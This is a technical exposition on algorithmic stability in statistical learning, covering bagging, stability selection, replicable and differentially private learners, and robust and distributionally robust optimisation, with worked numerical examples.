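A single quantity cannot correlate strongly with each of a thousand independent ones, because its squared correlations with them add up to at most 1. Since $Y$ lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 1/4, so the squared covariances add up to at most $p(1-p)/4$ and the squared changes to at most $p/(4(1-p))$. Dividing by $n$ bounds the average squared change, so the change can be large for only a few examples. Fixing the subsample size introduces a slight dependence, which replaces $n$ with $n-1$.

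The theorem bounds an average over the removed examples because no such bound holds for the worst one. Suppose a learner memorises its inputs, returning 1 for any input in its training set and 0 otherwise. If the test input matches only training example 7, half the subsamples contain that example and the bagged prediction is 0.5. Removing example 7 lowers the prediction to 0, and this change of 0.5 does not shrink as the sample grows. Removing any of the other 999 examples changes the prediction by only 0.0005. The average squared change equals the largest that the theorem permits, so this part of the bound can't be improved without assumptions about the learner.

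The same memorising learner shows that bagging need not close the generalisation gap. Average stability equals the gap when it is measured by the change in loss on the example added or removed, and for this learner that change is 0.5 at every training example. Soloff and colleagues point out that a bagged learner's training error may be a poor guide to its risk. A better guide is the leave-one-out error, which averages the loss on each example of a solution trained without that example.

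The earlier two-feature learner with the 81% shortcut shows how much the guarantee covers. Suppose the features are tied in a sample of 200, with each being the only correct one on 31 examples. Without bagging, the learner picks between them at random, but removing one example on which only the core feature was right makes it certain to pick the shortcut. With bagging on half-size subsamples, the same removal raises the share of subsamples that choose the shortcut only from 50% to about 55%. But if all 200 examples are redrawn, that share varies almost evenly between 0 and 100%, and it differs by about 33 percentage points on average between two fresh samples. If the bagged learner has to return a yes-or-no label, it follows the majority of subsamples, which nearly always favours the feature that leads in the full sample. Two fresh samples then lead to different features about as often as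 they did without bagging.

The guarantee also assumes an average over all possible subsamples. When only $B$ subsamples are averaged, the allowed change grows by $\sqrt{(2/B)\ln(4/\delta')}$ and the fraction of exceptions grows by $\delta'$, which the analyst chooses. With 10,000 subsamples and $\delta' = 0.01$, a guarantee of 0.05 for all but 10% of examples becomes about 0.085 for all but 11%. With the 25 subsamples Breiman used, the guarantee rules out almost nothing. In simulations with 10,000 subsamples, bagging brought an unstable logistic regression and a deep regression tree within the theoretical limit. When the logistic regression was trained on 1,000 examples instead of 500, the single model was about as stable as the bagged one.

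### Why one cannot simply test for stability

An analyst might prefer to test whether a learner is already stable, and to pay for averaging only if it is not. Kim and Barber (2021), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, studied tests that may run the learner as often as they like, on real, resampled or simulated data, but cannot inspect how it works. They call a learner stable if removing one example changes the prediction at a new input by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\delta$. A valid test must wrongly certify an unstable learner with probability at most $\alpha$, whatever the learner and the data source. If the analyst has $N$ examples and wants to certify training on $n$, such a test certifies even a perfectly stable learner with probability at most

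$$\alpha\,(1-\delta)^{-N/n}.$$

For $\alpha$ = 5%, $\delta$ = 10% and $N = n$, this is 5.6%, hardly better than certifying at random.

A learner may be unstable only when its training set contains a rare kind of example. If an analyst's data contain no such example, the learner's output will be identical to a stable learner's. Simulating more data doesn't solve this if there are infinitely many values to try. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (Luo and Barber, 2024) extends the result to data of any type, including categorical data. When data are limited, exhaustive search is essentially the only way to certify stability that is always valid.

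More data solve the problem. Kim and Barber describe a test that splits the data into separate training sets, trains on each with and without one example, and counts the large changes. To certify training on 1,000 examples at the levels above, the test needs 29 sets with no large changes, or 29,000 labelled examples. But the certificate covers only training on 1,000 examples, and an analyst with 29,000 would usually want to train on all of them. Bagging doesn't need this test because its stability follows from its construction.

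### Other perturbations

Dropping examples at random protects against the loss of an example. Barber and Samworth generalise this to other changes in the data. Let $Q$ be any random perturbation of the data set, such as subsampling or added noise, and let $A_Q(z)$ be the average output of the learner $A$ over perturbed versions of the data $z$. As before, $P$ is a distribution over pairs of original and altered data. If the outputs lie between 0 and 1, their theorem is equivalent to

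$$\mathbb{E}_P\left[(A_Q(Z)-A_Q(Z'))^2\right] \le \frac14 \sup_{|f|\le 1}\mathbb{E}_P\left[(f_Q(Z)-f_Q(Z'))^2\right],$$

where $f$ ranges over all functions of the data with values between −1 and 1, and $f_Q$ is the average of $f$ over the perturbation. The right side measures how much of the change from $Z$ to $Z'$ can still show after averaging. If the perturbation masks the change well, no function can reveal much of it. In this form the inequality is almost immediate, since $A - 1/2$ is half of such a function. It is useful because the right side does not involve the learner, so one calculation covers all learners.

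For deletion and subsampling, the calculation reproduces the bagging bound. With 1,000 examples and half-size subsamples, the average squared change is at most 0.00025, so the root-mean-square change is at most about 0.016.

Averaging needs a weaker kind of masking than privacy. The output may depend heavily on a few examples, but not on many at once. Privacy would mean that nobody who saw the perturbed data could tell which example was missing. Half-size subsamples don't provide that, because each example is visible in half of them. A bound based on privacy would limit the average squared change only to 0.25, a thousand times more.

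Suppose the data are 1,000 numbers between −1 and 1, and corruption replaces one of them, chosen at random, with another number in that range. The analyst averages over data sets with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every number. The average squared change in the result is then at most $(e^{4/\sigma^2}-1)/4000$. The typical change is at most 0.021 for σ = 2 and 0.116 for σ = 1, but for σ = 0.5 the bound is far above 1, which is too large to be useful. With ten corrupted numbers, even σ = 2 is not enough noise to give a useful bound. Heavy-tailed Cauchy noise masks large corruptions better, because the bound for a single corrupted number then grows with the square of the corruption's size instead of exponentially.

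Noise with σ = 2 is as large as the range of the data, and a learner trained on such data may be stable only because it has learned very little. The theorem doesn't limit how much learning is lost. Barber and Samworth leave open how far an averaged learner departs from the original.

### Keeping the features that most subsamples choose

An average of lasso solutions gives some weight to every feature that any subsample selected, so the list of features is no longer short. *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) proposed counting how often each feature is selected instead. The procedure runs a selection method such as the lasso on many random halves of the data, and keeps a feature only if its selection frequency reaches a threshold τ, such as 0.9, for at least one of the penalty strengths considered. This is perhaps the most direct way to prefer stable solutions, since stability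 is the condition for keeping a feature.

The procedure comes with a bound on mistakes. If there are $d$ features and the method selects $q$ of them on average from each half, counting all the penalty strengths together, the expected number of irrelevant features in the final list is at most

$$\frac{1}{2\tau-1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{d}.$$

Meinshausen and Bühlmann's example has 4,088 gene-expression measurements from each of 115 bacterial samples. If the lasso selects 40 genes on each half of the samples, the bound on the expected number of irrelevant genes selected is 0.49 for τ = 0.9 and 1.96 for τ = 0.6.

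To test how the method handles noise, they shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, which destroyed any link between the shuffled genes and the outcome, vitamin production. The ordinary lasso, with a penalty chosen by cross-validation, selected 14 shuffled genes. At least four of the six intact genes stood out clearly by selection frequency, and a variant that also randomises the lasso ranked all six above every shuffled gene. The six came from the 200 genes most strongly associated with the outcome, so weaker signals would have been harder to find.

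The bound assumes that the method does no worse than random guessing and that the irrelevant features are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change the selection probabilities. Real genes are unlikely to meet the second condition. Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, modified the procedure to use pairs of non-overlapping halves, and *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022) notes that their bounds need neither assumption. However, these bounds concern features that the original method rarely selects, rather than truly irrelevant ones, so they do not cover a feature that is consistently selected for a bad reason.

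Correlated features cause the opposite error, because they split the selections between them. In the thermometer example with correct weights of 2 and 0, the lasso selected the first thermometer in 81% of fresh samples and the second in 49%. If random halves of one data set gave the same frequencies, a threshold of 90% would reject both thermometers, even though the lasso would select at least one of them in every half. Meinshausen and Bühlmann mention counting instead how often a method selects at least one member of a related set. This would keep the pair, but the analyst has to decide beforehand which features belong together.

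### How much accuracy stability costs

A learner that ignores its data is perfectly stable, so at some point further stability must reduce accuracy. *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation* (Chakraborty, Luo and Barber, 2026) locates that point for several problems. The simplest is to estimate the mean of a distribution from $n$ numbers drawn from it, all between −1 and 1. Replacing one number changes the sample mean by at most $2/n$. For $n = 1{,}000$, the table gives the best possible mean squared error under the worst-case distribution for each limit on how much replacing one number may change the estimate.

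| Largest permitted change | Best mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 0.0020 | 0.0009 |
| 0.0018 | 0.01 |
| 0.0010 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 |

Making the estimate 10% more stable than the sample mean multiplies the error by about eleven. Changing a sample of all −1s into a sample of all 1s takes 1,000 replacements. An estimate that moves by at most 0.001 per replacement covers at most 1 of the distance of 2 between −1 and 1, so it must be wrong by at least 0.5 at one end.

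For bounded data, limiting the average change has almost the same effect as limiting the largest change, but the effects differ when the data can contain extreme values. If only the mean and variance are bounded, an estimator can achieve the best error rate with an average change of order $1/n$, but its largest change must be allowed to reach order $1/\sqrt{n}$. An estimator that limits the largest change more tightly has to discard extreme values, and it gradually loses accuracy as the limit tightens. Chakraborty and colleagues find the same contrast in regression with curves of unknown shape. This favours average guarantees like bagging's, which can hold where a worst-case guarantee would reduce accuracy.

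Bagging with half-size subsamples doesn't make the estimate of a mean less accurate, because the average of all the subsample means is the sample mean. But a learner that needs a lot of data may well be less accurate if it trains on 500 examples when 1,000 are available. The analyst can use larger subsamples and accept less stability. The limit on the typical change in an output between 0 and 1 is 0.005 with subsamples of 100, 0.016 with subsamples of 500, and 0.047 with subsamples of 900.

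### Subsamples of a single source

The bagging guarantee does not require independent training examples, and it holds for every test input, so it still applies after a distribution shift. But it limits only how much the prediction depends on individual training examples, and a feature that misleads the learner in the full sample usually misleads it in the subsamples too.

In the two-feature example with the 95% shortcut, a learner trained on a random half of the 200 training examples picks the core feature less than once in a thousand times. The bagged learner therefore follows the shortcut, and its accuracy falls from 95% to 10% after the shift, just as it did without bagging. Stability selection would typically keep the shortcut and reject the core feature at any of the usual thresholds. With the 81% shortcut, the majority vote almost always goes to whichever feature does better in the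 full sample, so accuracy after the shift is still either 10% or 80%, depending on which training sample was drawn.

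## Learners that return the same solution from fresh data

Bagging limits the effect of any single training example, but two fresh samples can still lead a bagged learner to different solutions. The strictest form of stability under redrawing requires the identical solution from two independent samples. Bun, Livni and Moran (2020), in *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction*, introduced a version of this requirement called global stability. A learner $A$ has global stability $\eta$ if for every source there is some solution $h$ that it returns with probability at least $\eta$:

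$$\Pr_{S}[A(S)=h]\ge\eta.$$

The global stability η may be small. A learner that chooses among 100 solutions has an η of at least 1%, since it must return one of them at least that often. If the learner always fits its $n$ training examples perfectly, this repeated solution still has a risk of at most $\ln(1/\eta)/n$, because a solution with risk $r$ fits $n$ examples with probability $(1-r)^n$, which is at most $e^{-rn}$, and the learner cannot return it more often than it fits. For η = 1% and 1,000 examples, the risk is at most 0.46%.

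### Why agreement stops at one half

Someone repeating a study might want the same answer 99% of the time, but a deterministic learner cannot guarantee even 51%, except on trivial tasks. Suppose it has to estimate a coin's chance of heads, $p$. If $p = 0$, every flip is tails and the learner always returns the same answer, say "0". If $p = 1$, every flip is heads and it must return a different answer. As $p$ rises from 0 to 1, the probability of each possible sample changes continuously, so the probability that the learner returns "0" goes continuously from 1 to 0 and is exactly one half for some $p$. At that $p$, two runs on fresh samples both return "0" with probability ¼, and they agree on some other answer with probability at most ¼, so they agree at most half the time.

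Private random choices don't help, because the probability of each answer still changes continuously with $p$. Hopkins and Moran (2025), in *The Role of Randomness in Stability*, state the limit for every task where no single answer is acceptable for all sources.

For many tasks the limit is far lower. Chase, Moran and Yehudayoff (2023), in *Replicability and stability in learning*, consider a learner that must label $d$ points, where any combination of plus and minus labels may be correct. They prove that the best possible global stability is $1/d$. With 100 points, no learner can guarantee returning the same solution more than 1% of the time.

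A learner can reach this limit by restricting its outputs to a short list. It estimates how often each point occurs, picks a random cut-off, copies the observed label of every point more common than the cut-off, and labels the rest plus. With enough data, the ranking of the points by frequency hardly changes between samples wherever it affects the output. The output then depends only on how many points pass the cut-off, so there are at most $d$ possible outputs.

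Chase and colleagues call a learner list replicable if, for each source, there is a list of $L$ accurate solutions that is almost certain to contain the learner's output. They prove that the best global stability for a class of solutions equals one divided by the shortest possible list length. To turn a globally stable learner into a list-replicable one, an analyst runs it on many separate batches of data and returns an accurate solution that recurs often enough. If one solution comes up with probability 31%, at most three solutions can recur more than a quarter of the time, so a list of three is enough.

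### Rounding with a shared random offset

The one-half limit does not apply if both runs use the same random choices. Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, proposed a definition that allows this, which later papers call replicability. A learner is ρ-replicable if for every source

$$\Pr_{S,S',r}[A(S;r)=A(S';r)]\ge 1-\rho,$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are independent samples and $r$ is a random string that both runs share. In practice $r$ is the seed, which a laboratory can publish along with its code, as *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) points out. Like the other forms of stability, replicability does not require accuracy.

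Suppose two laboratories each flip the same fair coin 10,000 times to estimate its chance of heads. Each estimate has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/10{,}000} = 0.005$, and the two estimates are identical only about 0.6% of the time. If the laboratories round their estimates to the nearest 0.1, with fixed boundaries at 0.45 and 0.55, they will almost always agree. But if the coin's chance of heads is 0.55, their estimates will fall on opposite sides of a boundary about half the time, and they will report different values.

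They can avoid this by shifting the whole grid by a random amount between 0 and 0.1, and using the same shift in both laboratories. The reports now differ only if a boundary falls between the two estimates. For estimates a distance $D$ apart, this has probability $D/0.1$. The difference between the estimates is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.005 × √2 = 0.0071, so the average distance is 0.0071 × √(2/π) = 0.0056. The laboratories therefore disagree with probability

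$$\frac{0.0056}{0.1}=5.6\%.$$

For a coin with a 30% chance of heads, the figure is 5.2%. Rounding makes the estimate less accurate. It can move an estimate by up to 0.05, and it raises the typical (root-mean-square) error from 0.005 to 0.029.

| Flips in each laboratory | Grid width | Largest rounding error | Chance of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 5.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 28% |
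| 250,000 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 5.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.56% |

Reducing the disagreement by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many flips. Impagliazzo and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this when the task is to decide whether a coin's chance of heads is at least ½ + τ or at most ½ − τ. An ordinary learner needs about $1/\tau^2$ flips, and a ρ-replicable one needs about $1/(\tau^2\rho^2)$. For 99% agreement (ρ = 0.01), the replicable learner needs around 10,000 times as many flips as the ordinary one, up to constants.

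For any one shift, the procedure is still deterministic, so two runs disagree half the time on some coins. But the problem coins differ from shift to shift, and no coin is a problem for more than a small share of the shifts, so a few random bits are enough. If the laboratories use seven random bits to choose among 128 evenly spaced shifts, and flip the coin often enough, at most one shift puts a boundary very close to the true chance of heads. The reports then disagree less than 1% of the time.

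Hopkins and Moran show that this holds generally. If the best global stability for a task is η, the number of shared bits needed for more than 50% agreement is within one bit of $\log_2(1/\eta)$. Reducing the disagreement to ρ takes at most about $\log_2(1/\rho)$ more bits. For η = 1/100, seven bits are enough for more than 50% agreement, and 14 are enough for 99%. But using fewer random bits can require much more data, because the construction reruns a learner many times.

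### Differential privacy and online learning

Differential privacy is a form of stability that protects the people whose records are in a data set. A randomised learner is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one record and any set $O$ of outcomes,

$$\Pr[A(S)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(S')\in O]+\delta.$$

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, one person's record can make an outcome at most 10.5% more likely, in relative terms.

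A learner that always picks the best-scoring solution is not private, because a single example can change its choice. *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes* (Moran and Yan, 2026) builds on a standard remedy, the exponential mechanism, which picks each solution with a probability that grows with its score. For the earlier learner with two features, the mechanism picks the shortcut with probability $1/(1+e^{-\varepsilon k/2})$, where $k$ is the shortcut's lead in matches. At ε = 0.1, this probability is 52% for a lead of 2 and 82% for a lead of 30. Adding or removing one example changes the lead by at most 1, and so changes the probability by at most 1.25 percentage points.

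A private learner's output probabilities must stay similar when one record changes, whatever the data set. A replicable learner must, with high probability, return the same output when the whole sample is redrawn from the same source. Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues (2023) nevertheless prove in *Stability is Stable* that either kind of learner can be converted into the other.

The private two-feature learner can be made replicable by having two runs share a random number between 0 and 1. Each run picks the shortcut if its probability of doing so exceeds that number. With the 81% shortcut and 200 examples, two runs on fresh samples then pick different features about 11% of the time, compared with 48% for the original learner. This works because the effects of replacing all 200 examples mostly cancel out, so the leads in two fresh samples differ by only about 9 on average.

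In general, redrawing $n$ examples shifts a count taken over them by about $\sqrt{n}$, so the privacy parameter ε has to be about $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a redraw to make little difference. If a private learner needs $m$ examples for ε = 1, it typically needs about $m/\varepsilon$ for a smaller ε. Setting ε = $1/\sqrt{n}$ gives $n = m\sqrt{n}$, or $n = m^2$. This rough estimate matches the near-quadratic increase in sample size that Bun and colleagues prove for converting a private learner into a replicable one. Their conversion assumes a finite set of outcomes and can take an impractical amount of computation. Bun and colleagues also construct a problem that is easy to solve privately but that no efficient algorithm can solve replicably unless public-key cryptography is insecure.

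Converting a replicable learner into a private one is simpler than the reverse. An analyst splits the data into batches, runs the learner on each batch with the same seed, and uses a private method to select an output that recurs often. One person's record affects only one batch, so it has little influence on the result.

Private learning and replicable learning are both possible for exactly the classes that can be learned online. An online learner receives inputs one at a time, predicts each label, and then learns the correct one. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the number of mistakes an opponent can force the best online learner to make when some rule in the class fits all the labels. *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* (2018) proved that private learning is impossible if this number is infinite, and Bun, Livni and Moran proved that it is possible whenever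 the number is finite. Their proof uses the fact that once an online learner has made the maximum number of mistakes, it must have identified the correct rule exactly, whatever sample it saw.

This excludes some very simple classes. A threshold rule labels every number above some cut as 1 and every number below it as 0. An opponent can ask about the midpoint of the range, declare the prediction wrong, and repeat this in the half that remains. This forces 10 mistakes if there are 1,024 possible cuts, and unlimited mistakes if the cut can be anywhere on a line. Thresholds on a line therefore have no private or replicable learner, although ordinary learning is easy. A shared random grid fails here because the learner must work for every data source, including one whose inputs all lie between two neighbouring grid lines. Linear classifiers in two or more dimensions have the same problem.

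The Littlestone dimension $d$ is finite for every finite class and for rules defined by equations, such as whether a point lies on a certain plane. The first general method for private learning needed an amount of data that grew doubly exponentially with $d$. Later work reduced this to roughly $d^5$, and in October 2026 Moran and Yan reduced it to about $d\log d$. Their theorem concerns only the amount of data and does not provide a fast algorithm.

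### Noisy labels and large margins

The guarantee of global stability for classes with a finite Littlestone dimension assumes that some rule in the class fits the source perfectly. An agnostic learner doesn't make this assumption and aims to come within some excess error of the best rule in the class. *Local Borsuk-Ulam, Stability, and Replicability* (2023) defines the shortest list for this setting too. Keeping the list short is much harder here, since only finite classes allow a single level of global stability that holds for every excess error.

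Blondal, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Stability and List-Replicability for Agnostic Learners*, show that the problem is no easier when the best rule is known to be nearly perfect. Mixing in many copies of one example with a known label can always make the best error small, but it leaves the original problem just as hard. If global stability is allowed to decrease as the excess error shrinks, however, a stable agnostic learner exists for exactly the classes with a finite Littlestone dimension. Hopkins and Moran independently proved an equivalent result.

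If no input lies within a fixed margin of the boundary, the amount of data needed to learn a linear classifier doesn't depend on the number of features. This remains true for private learners and for replicable learners with a shared random seed. Two laboratories that use the same published seed could agree on a classifier 99% of the time. In *Borsuk-Ulam and Replicable Learning of Large-Margin Halfspaces*, Blondal, Hatami and colleagues (2025) prove that without a shared seed, the shortest list that covers a learner's likely outputs has between $d/2+1$ and $d$ classifiers, where $d$ is the number of features. For 1,000 features the list has at least 501 classifiers, so no learner without a shared seed can guarantee the same classifier with a probability above about 0.2%.

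### Agreement on most inputs

Someone who only wants predictions may not need identical solutions. For example, a threshold learner might place its cut halfway between the two closest examples with opposite labels. If each run draws 1,000 fresh examples uniformly at random between 0 and 1, two runs almost never return the same cut, but on average they disagree on fewer than one new input in 1,000.

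*Approximate Replicability in Learning* (Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye, 2026) defines two weaker requirements of this kind. Pointwise replicability requires two runs to give any fixed input the same label with high probability. Approximate replicability requires that, with high probability, the two runs agree on most inputs. An analyst can make any ordinary learner meet either requirement by running it on about $1/\rho^2$ fresh samples and combining the runs' predictions. For each input, the method returns 1 if the share of runs that predict 1 exceeds a random threshold that both laboratories use for that input.

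The arithmetic is the same as for the coin. Suppose half of all samples lead the learner to label some input 1. Two single runs then disagree on that input half the time, and two majority votes disagree about as often. If each laboratory runs the learner on 100 fresh samples, the share of runs that label the input 1 has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the two laboratories' shares differ by 0.056 on average. If both laboratories compare their shares with the same random threshold between 0 and 1, they disagree only 5.6% of the time. If the original learner needed 200 examples, each laboratory needs 100 samples of 200, or 20,000 examples.

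The random thresholds can harm accuracy when a few inputs make up most of the data. Suppose two inputs are equally common and both have the label 1, but every rule in the class labels exactly one of them −1. The best rule has an error of 50%. If the reruns are evenly split between the two rules, the thresholds label both inputs −1 about a quarter of the time, and the error is then 100%. An anonymous reviewer found this counterexample to an earlier version of the method. The corrected version learns the labels of common inputs directly, since the sample contains many examples of each, and uses thresholds only for the rest.

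A third option still requires identical solutions but lets the laboratories share a pool of unlabelled inputs as well as a seed. In the threshold problem, both laboratories can use the pool to see where inputs from the source fall and place their grid there. The table compares what each option requires for an excess error of α. Here $v$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the rules in a class can label in every possible way. The formulas leave out constants, logarithmic factors and terms that do not grow with $v$.

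| Requirement | Labelled examples | Example: $v$ = 10, α = ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | $v/\alpha^2$ | 1,000 |
| Agreement on a given input, or on most inputs | $v/(\rho^2\alpha^2)$ | 100,000 |
| Identical solutions, with about $v/\alpha$ shared unlabelled inputs | $v^2/(\rho^2\alpha^2)$ | 1,000,000 |

All three rows apply to every class that an ordinary learner can learn, including thresholds. Hopkins and colleagues also prove lower bounds showing that the factor $1/\rho^2$ is generally unavoidable, and that the weaker requirements and the shared-pool version still need shared randomness.

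### Two laboratories with different sources

Every guarantee that fresh samples will lead to the same result assumes that the samples come from the same source. If one laboratory's coin has a 50% chance of heads and another's has 52%, their estimates are typically 0.02 apart. When the estimates are rounded to a grid of width 0.1, the reported values differ about 20% of the time, and more flips do not lower that rate. Impagliazzo and colleagues leave open whether similar rounding methods could make learners robust to distribution shift.

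Agreement between two laboratories with the same source does not show that their solution will work elsewhere. When the private two-feature learner shares its random seed between runs, the seed largely determines which feature both laboratories use. With the 81% shortcut, about 52% of seeds lead to the shortcut, and accuracy then falls to 10% after the shift. With the 95% shortcut, about 81% of seeds lead to the shortcut. The remaining seeds lead to the core feature only because the mechanism sometimes picks the lower-scoring option, which lowers held-out accuracy at the original source by 15 points.

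## Training against the worst nearby data

With robust optimisation, an analyst states in advance how the training data might change and then trains for the worst of those changes. The method amounts to a game between the learner and an imaginary opponent. The learner picks weights $w$. The opponent knows $w$ and alters the training sample $S$ in whichever permitted way raises the loss most. The learner's best choice solves

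$$\min_w\ \max_{S'\in\,\mathcal U(S)} L(w,S'),$$

where $L(w,S')$ is the loss of the weights on the altered sample and the uncertainty set $\mathcal U(S)$ contains every sample that the opponent may produce. As Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2008), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, explain, the set carries no probabilities, so the solution has to cope with every change in it, however unlikely.

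In robust optimisation, the opponent alters the data after the learner has chosen a solution, and the learner does not train again. The method therefore limits how badly a fixed solution can do on altered data, while algorithmic stability concerns how much the solution would change if the learner trained on the altered data.

### A shared budget for moving the points

Take the support vector machine again, now with an offset $b$, so that a point's margin is $y(w\cdot x+b)$ and its hinge loss is zero once the margin reaches 1. Suppose the opponent may move the $n$ training points by $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n$, leaving the labels alone, as long as the distances add up to at most $c$. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that if no straight boundary separates the two classes, then for every $w$ and $b$

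$$\max_{\sum\|\delta_i\|\le c}\ \sum_{i=1}^n \max\big(0,\,1-y_i(w\cdot(x_i-\delta_i)+b)\big)=\sum_{i=1}^n \max\big(0,\,1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\big)+c\|w\|.$$

The worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the length of the weight vector, so minimizing the worst-case loss gives the same solutions as minimizing the penalized loss.

The proof first bounds how much loss the opponent can add. Moving a point by $\delta_i$ changes its margin by at most $\|w\|\|\delta_i\|$, and its hinge loss by no more than that, so the whole budget can add at most $c\|w\|$. The opponent can reach this bound because any boundary misclassifies at least one point when the classes overlap. That point already has a positive loss, so moving it farther onto the wrong side, perpendicular to the boundary, raises its loss by $\|w\|$ times the distance moved. Using the entire budget on that point therefore adds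 exactly $c\|w\|$.

Three points lie on a line, a positive one at −1, a negative one at 0.5 and a positive one at 2. With $w=1$ and $b=0$, their losses are 2, 1.5 and 0, a total of 3.5. An opponent with a budget of 0.6 can push the first point to −1.6, which raises the total by 0.6 × 1, to 4.1. Pushing the point at 2 by the same amount would leave its loss at zero. With $w=2$, pushing the first point to −1.6 raises the total by 0.6 × 2, from 5 to 6.2.

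If the classes don't overlap, the penalty is only an upper limit. With a positive point at 2, a negative one at −2 and $w=1$, both losses are zero, and they stay at zero after a move of 0.6, although the penalised objective is 0.6. This case is common in practice, because some popular support vector machines map their inputs into a space where the classes are always separable. (The usual penalty is on $\|w\|^2$ instead of $\|w\|$, but Xu and colleagues note that the two give the same solutions once one adjusts the strength of the penalty.)

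The opponent's budget covers all the points together. Earlier robust classifiers let every point move by up to $c$ at once, which can make the penalty as large as $nc\|w\|$. With 1,000 points, that is 1,000 times the penalty under a shared budget of $c$. Random measurement errors would rarely push every point in its most harmful direction, so the shared budget usually describes noise better.

The shape of the set matters as well as its size. If the first sensor is five times as noisy as the second, the analyst can let the opponent move the first reading five times as far, and the penalty becomes $c\sqrt{25w_1^2+w_2^2}$. The learner then relies more on the accurate sensor.

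A fresh sample from the same source can also be treated as an altered copy of the old one. Xu and colleagues use this to prove that the support vector machine is consistent, without relying on algorithmic stability. Where possible, they pair each new example with a training example that has the same label and lies within a distance $c$. The average training loss plus $c\|w\|$ is an upper bound on the loss on the paired examples, and the share of examples without a partner shrinks to zero as the sample grows, though possibly very slowly. For inputs in a unit square and $c=0.1$, the proof needs about 250,000 examples to guarantee partners for 90% of the new ones with 95% confidence. With ten features, it divides the inputs into about $10^{15}$ cells and needs more examples than cells.

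### Moving whole columns of the table

In regression, the penalty depends on how the opponent must divide the budget. Let $X$ be the data table, with one row per example and one column per feature, and let $y$ be the list of labels. If the opponent may shift each column by a vector of length at most $\lambda$, the worst-case error is

$$\max_{\|\Delta_j\|\le\lambda\ \text{for all } j}\ \|y-(X+\Delta)w\|=\|y-Xw\|+\lambda\sum_j|w_j|.$$

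The right-hand side is the lasso with the square root of the summed squared errors, and it has the same solutions as the usual form with a different penalty strength. If the opponent instead has a single limit for the whole table, so that the squares of all the changes add up to at most $\lambda^2$, the penalty becomes $\lambda\|w\|$ and the solutions are those of ridge regression.

The opponent's best move against the lasso is to shift every column parallel to the vector of existing errors. Suppose the errors on two examples are (3, −4), a vector of length 5, and the weights are 2 and −1. With $\lambda=0.5$, the opponent shifts the first column by (−0.3, 0.4) and the second by (0.3, −0.4). The errors become (3.9, −5.2), with length 6.5. This equals 5 + 0.5 × 3, where 3 is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

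The lasso can be robust to a change in the data even though, as shown earlier, it is not uniformly stable under that same change. In the example with 1,000 readings and one failed thermometer, replacing a single example shifts each column by a length of only 1, so the formula covers it. If the weights stay at 1.9 and 0, the root of the summed squared errors can rise by at most 1.9, and it rises from 3.16 to 3.74. If the lasso trains again on the altered table, however, its weights flip to 0 and 1.9. Calling a method robust therefore means very little without specifying which changes the opponent may make and whether the learner may train again afterwards.

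Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, worked out when a robust regression problem equals a penalised one, which it often doesn't. Suppose the opponent may change every entry of the table by up to $\lambda$, so that each error can grow by $\lambda\sum_j|w_j|$, or 1.5 in the example. Errors of 3 and −4 have a length of 5, as do errors of 5 and 0. The first pair can grow to 4.5 and −5.5, with a length of 7.11, and the second to 6.5 and 1.5, with a length of 6.67. The weights are the same in both cases, so adding a penalty that depends only on the weights can't give both lengths.

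The worst case still lies between $\|y-Xw\|+\lambda\sum_j|w_j|$ and the same expression with the penalty multiplied by $\sqrt n$, which is a factor of about 32 for 1,000 examples. The equivalence becomes exact again if the loss is the sum of the absolute errors or the largest absolute error. Bertsimas and Copenhaver show that when it is not exact, the robust and penalised problems may have no solution in common, whatever the strength of the penalty. An analyst therefore can't always get protection against a particular set of changes by adding a familiar penalty.

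### Moving probability

Robust optimisation treats all the changes in its set alike and looks only at the worst, which can make it too cautious, according to Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) has the opponent choose a probability distribution $Q$ from a set $\mathcal P$, often called an ambiguity set, and the learner minimises the worst expected loss:

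$$\min_w\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal P}\ \mathbb E_{Q}[\ell(w,z)].$$

Scarf used this approach in 1958 to decide how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. But very different distributions can have the same mean and variance, so later work mostly uses distributions near the empirical distribution $\hat P_n$, which gives each training example a probability of $1/n$.

One way to measure nearness is the Wasserstein distance. Think of a distribution as piles of sand. The distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, where work is the amount of sand times the distance it travels. In symbols,

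$$W(Q_1,Q_2)=\inf_{\pi}\int\|z-z'\|\,d\pi(z,z'),$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all plans for moving the probability in $Q_1$ so that it ends up as $Q_2$. If one distribution has half its probability at 0 and half at 1, and another has half at 0 and half at 1.4, the distance is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

Suppose the opponent can choose any distribution within a Wasserstein distance $r$ of the sample, again without changing the labels. The hinge loss of a linear classifier rises by at most $\|w\|$ for each unit that an input moves, so the expected loss can rise by at most $r\|w\|$. If the inputs may lie anywhere, the opponent can get as close to this limit as they like, even when the classes are separable. For example, with the earlier points at 2 and −2, $w=1$ and $r=0.3$, the opponent can move 1% of the total probability from the point at 2 to −28, which is 30 units to the left. The loss there is 29,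 so the expected loss is 0.29. Moving a smaller share further brings the expected loss closer to 0.3. The opponent could not raise the loss this much by moving whole training points with the same total budget.

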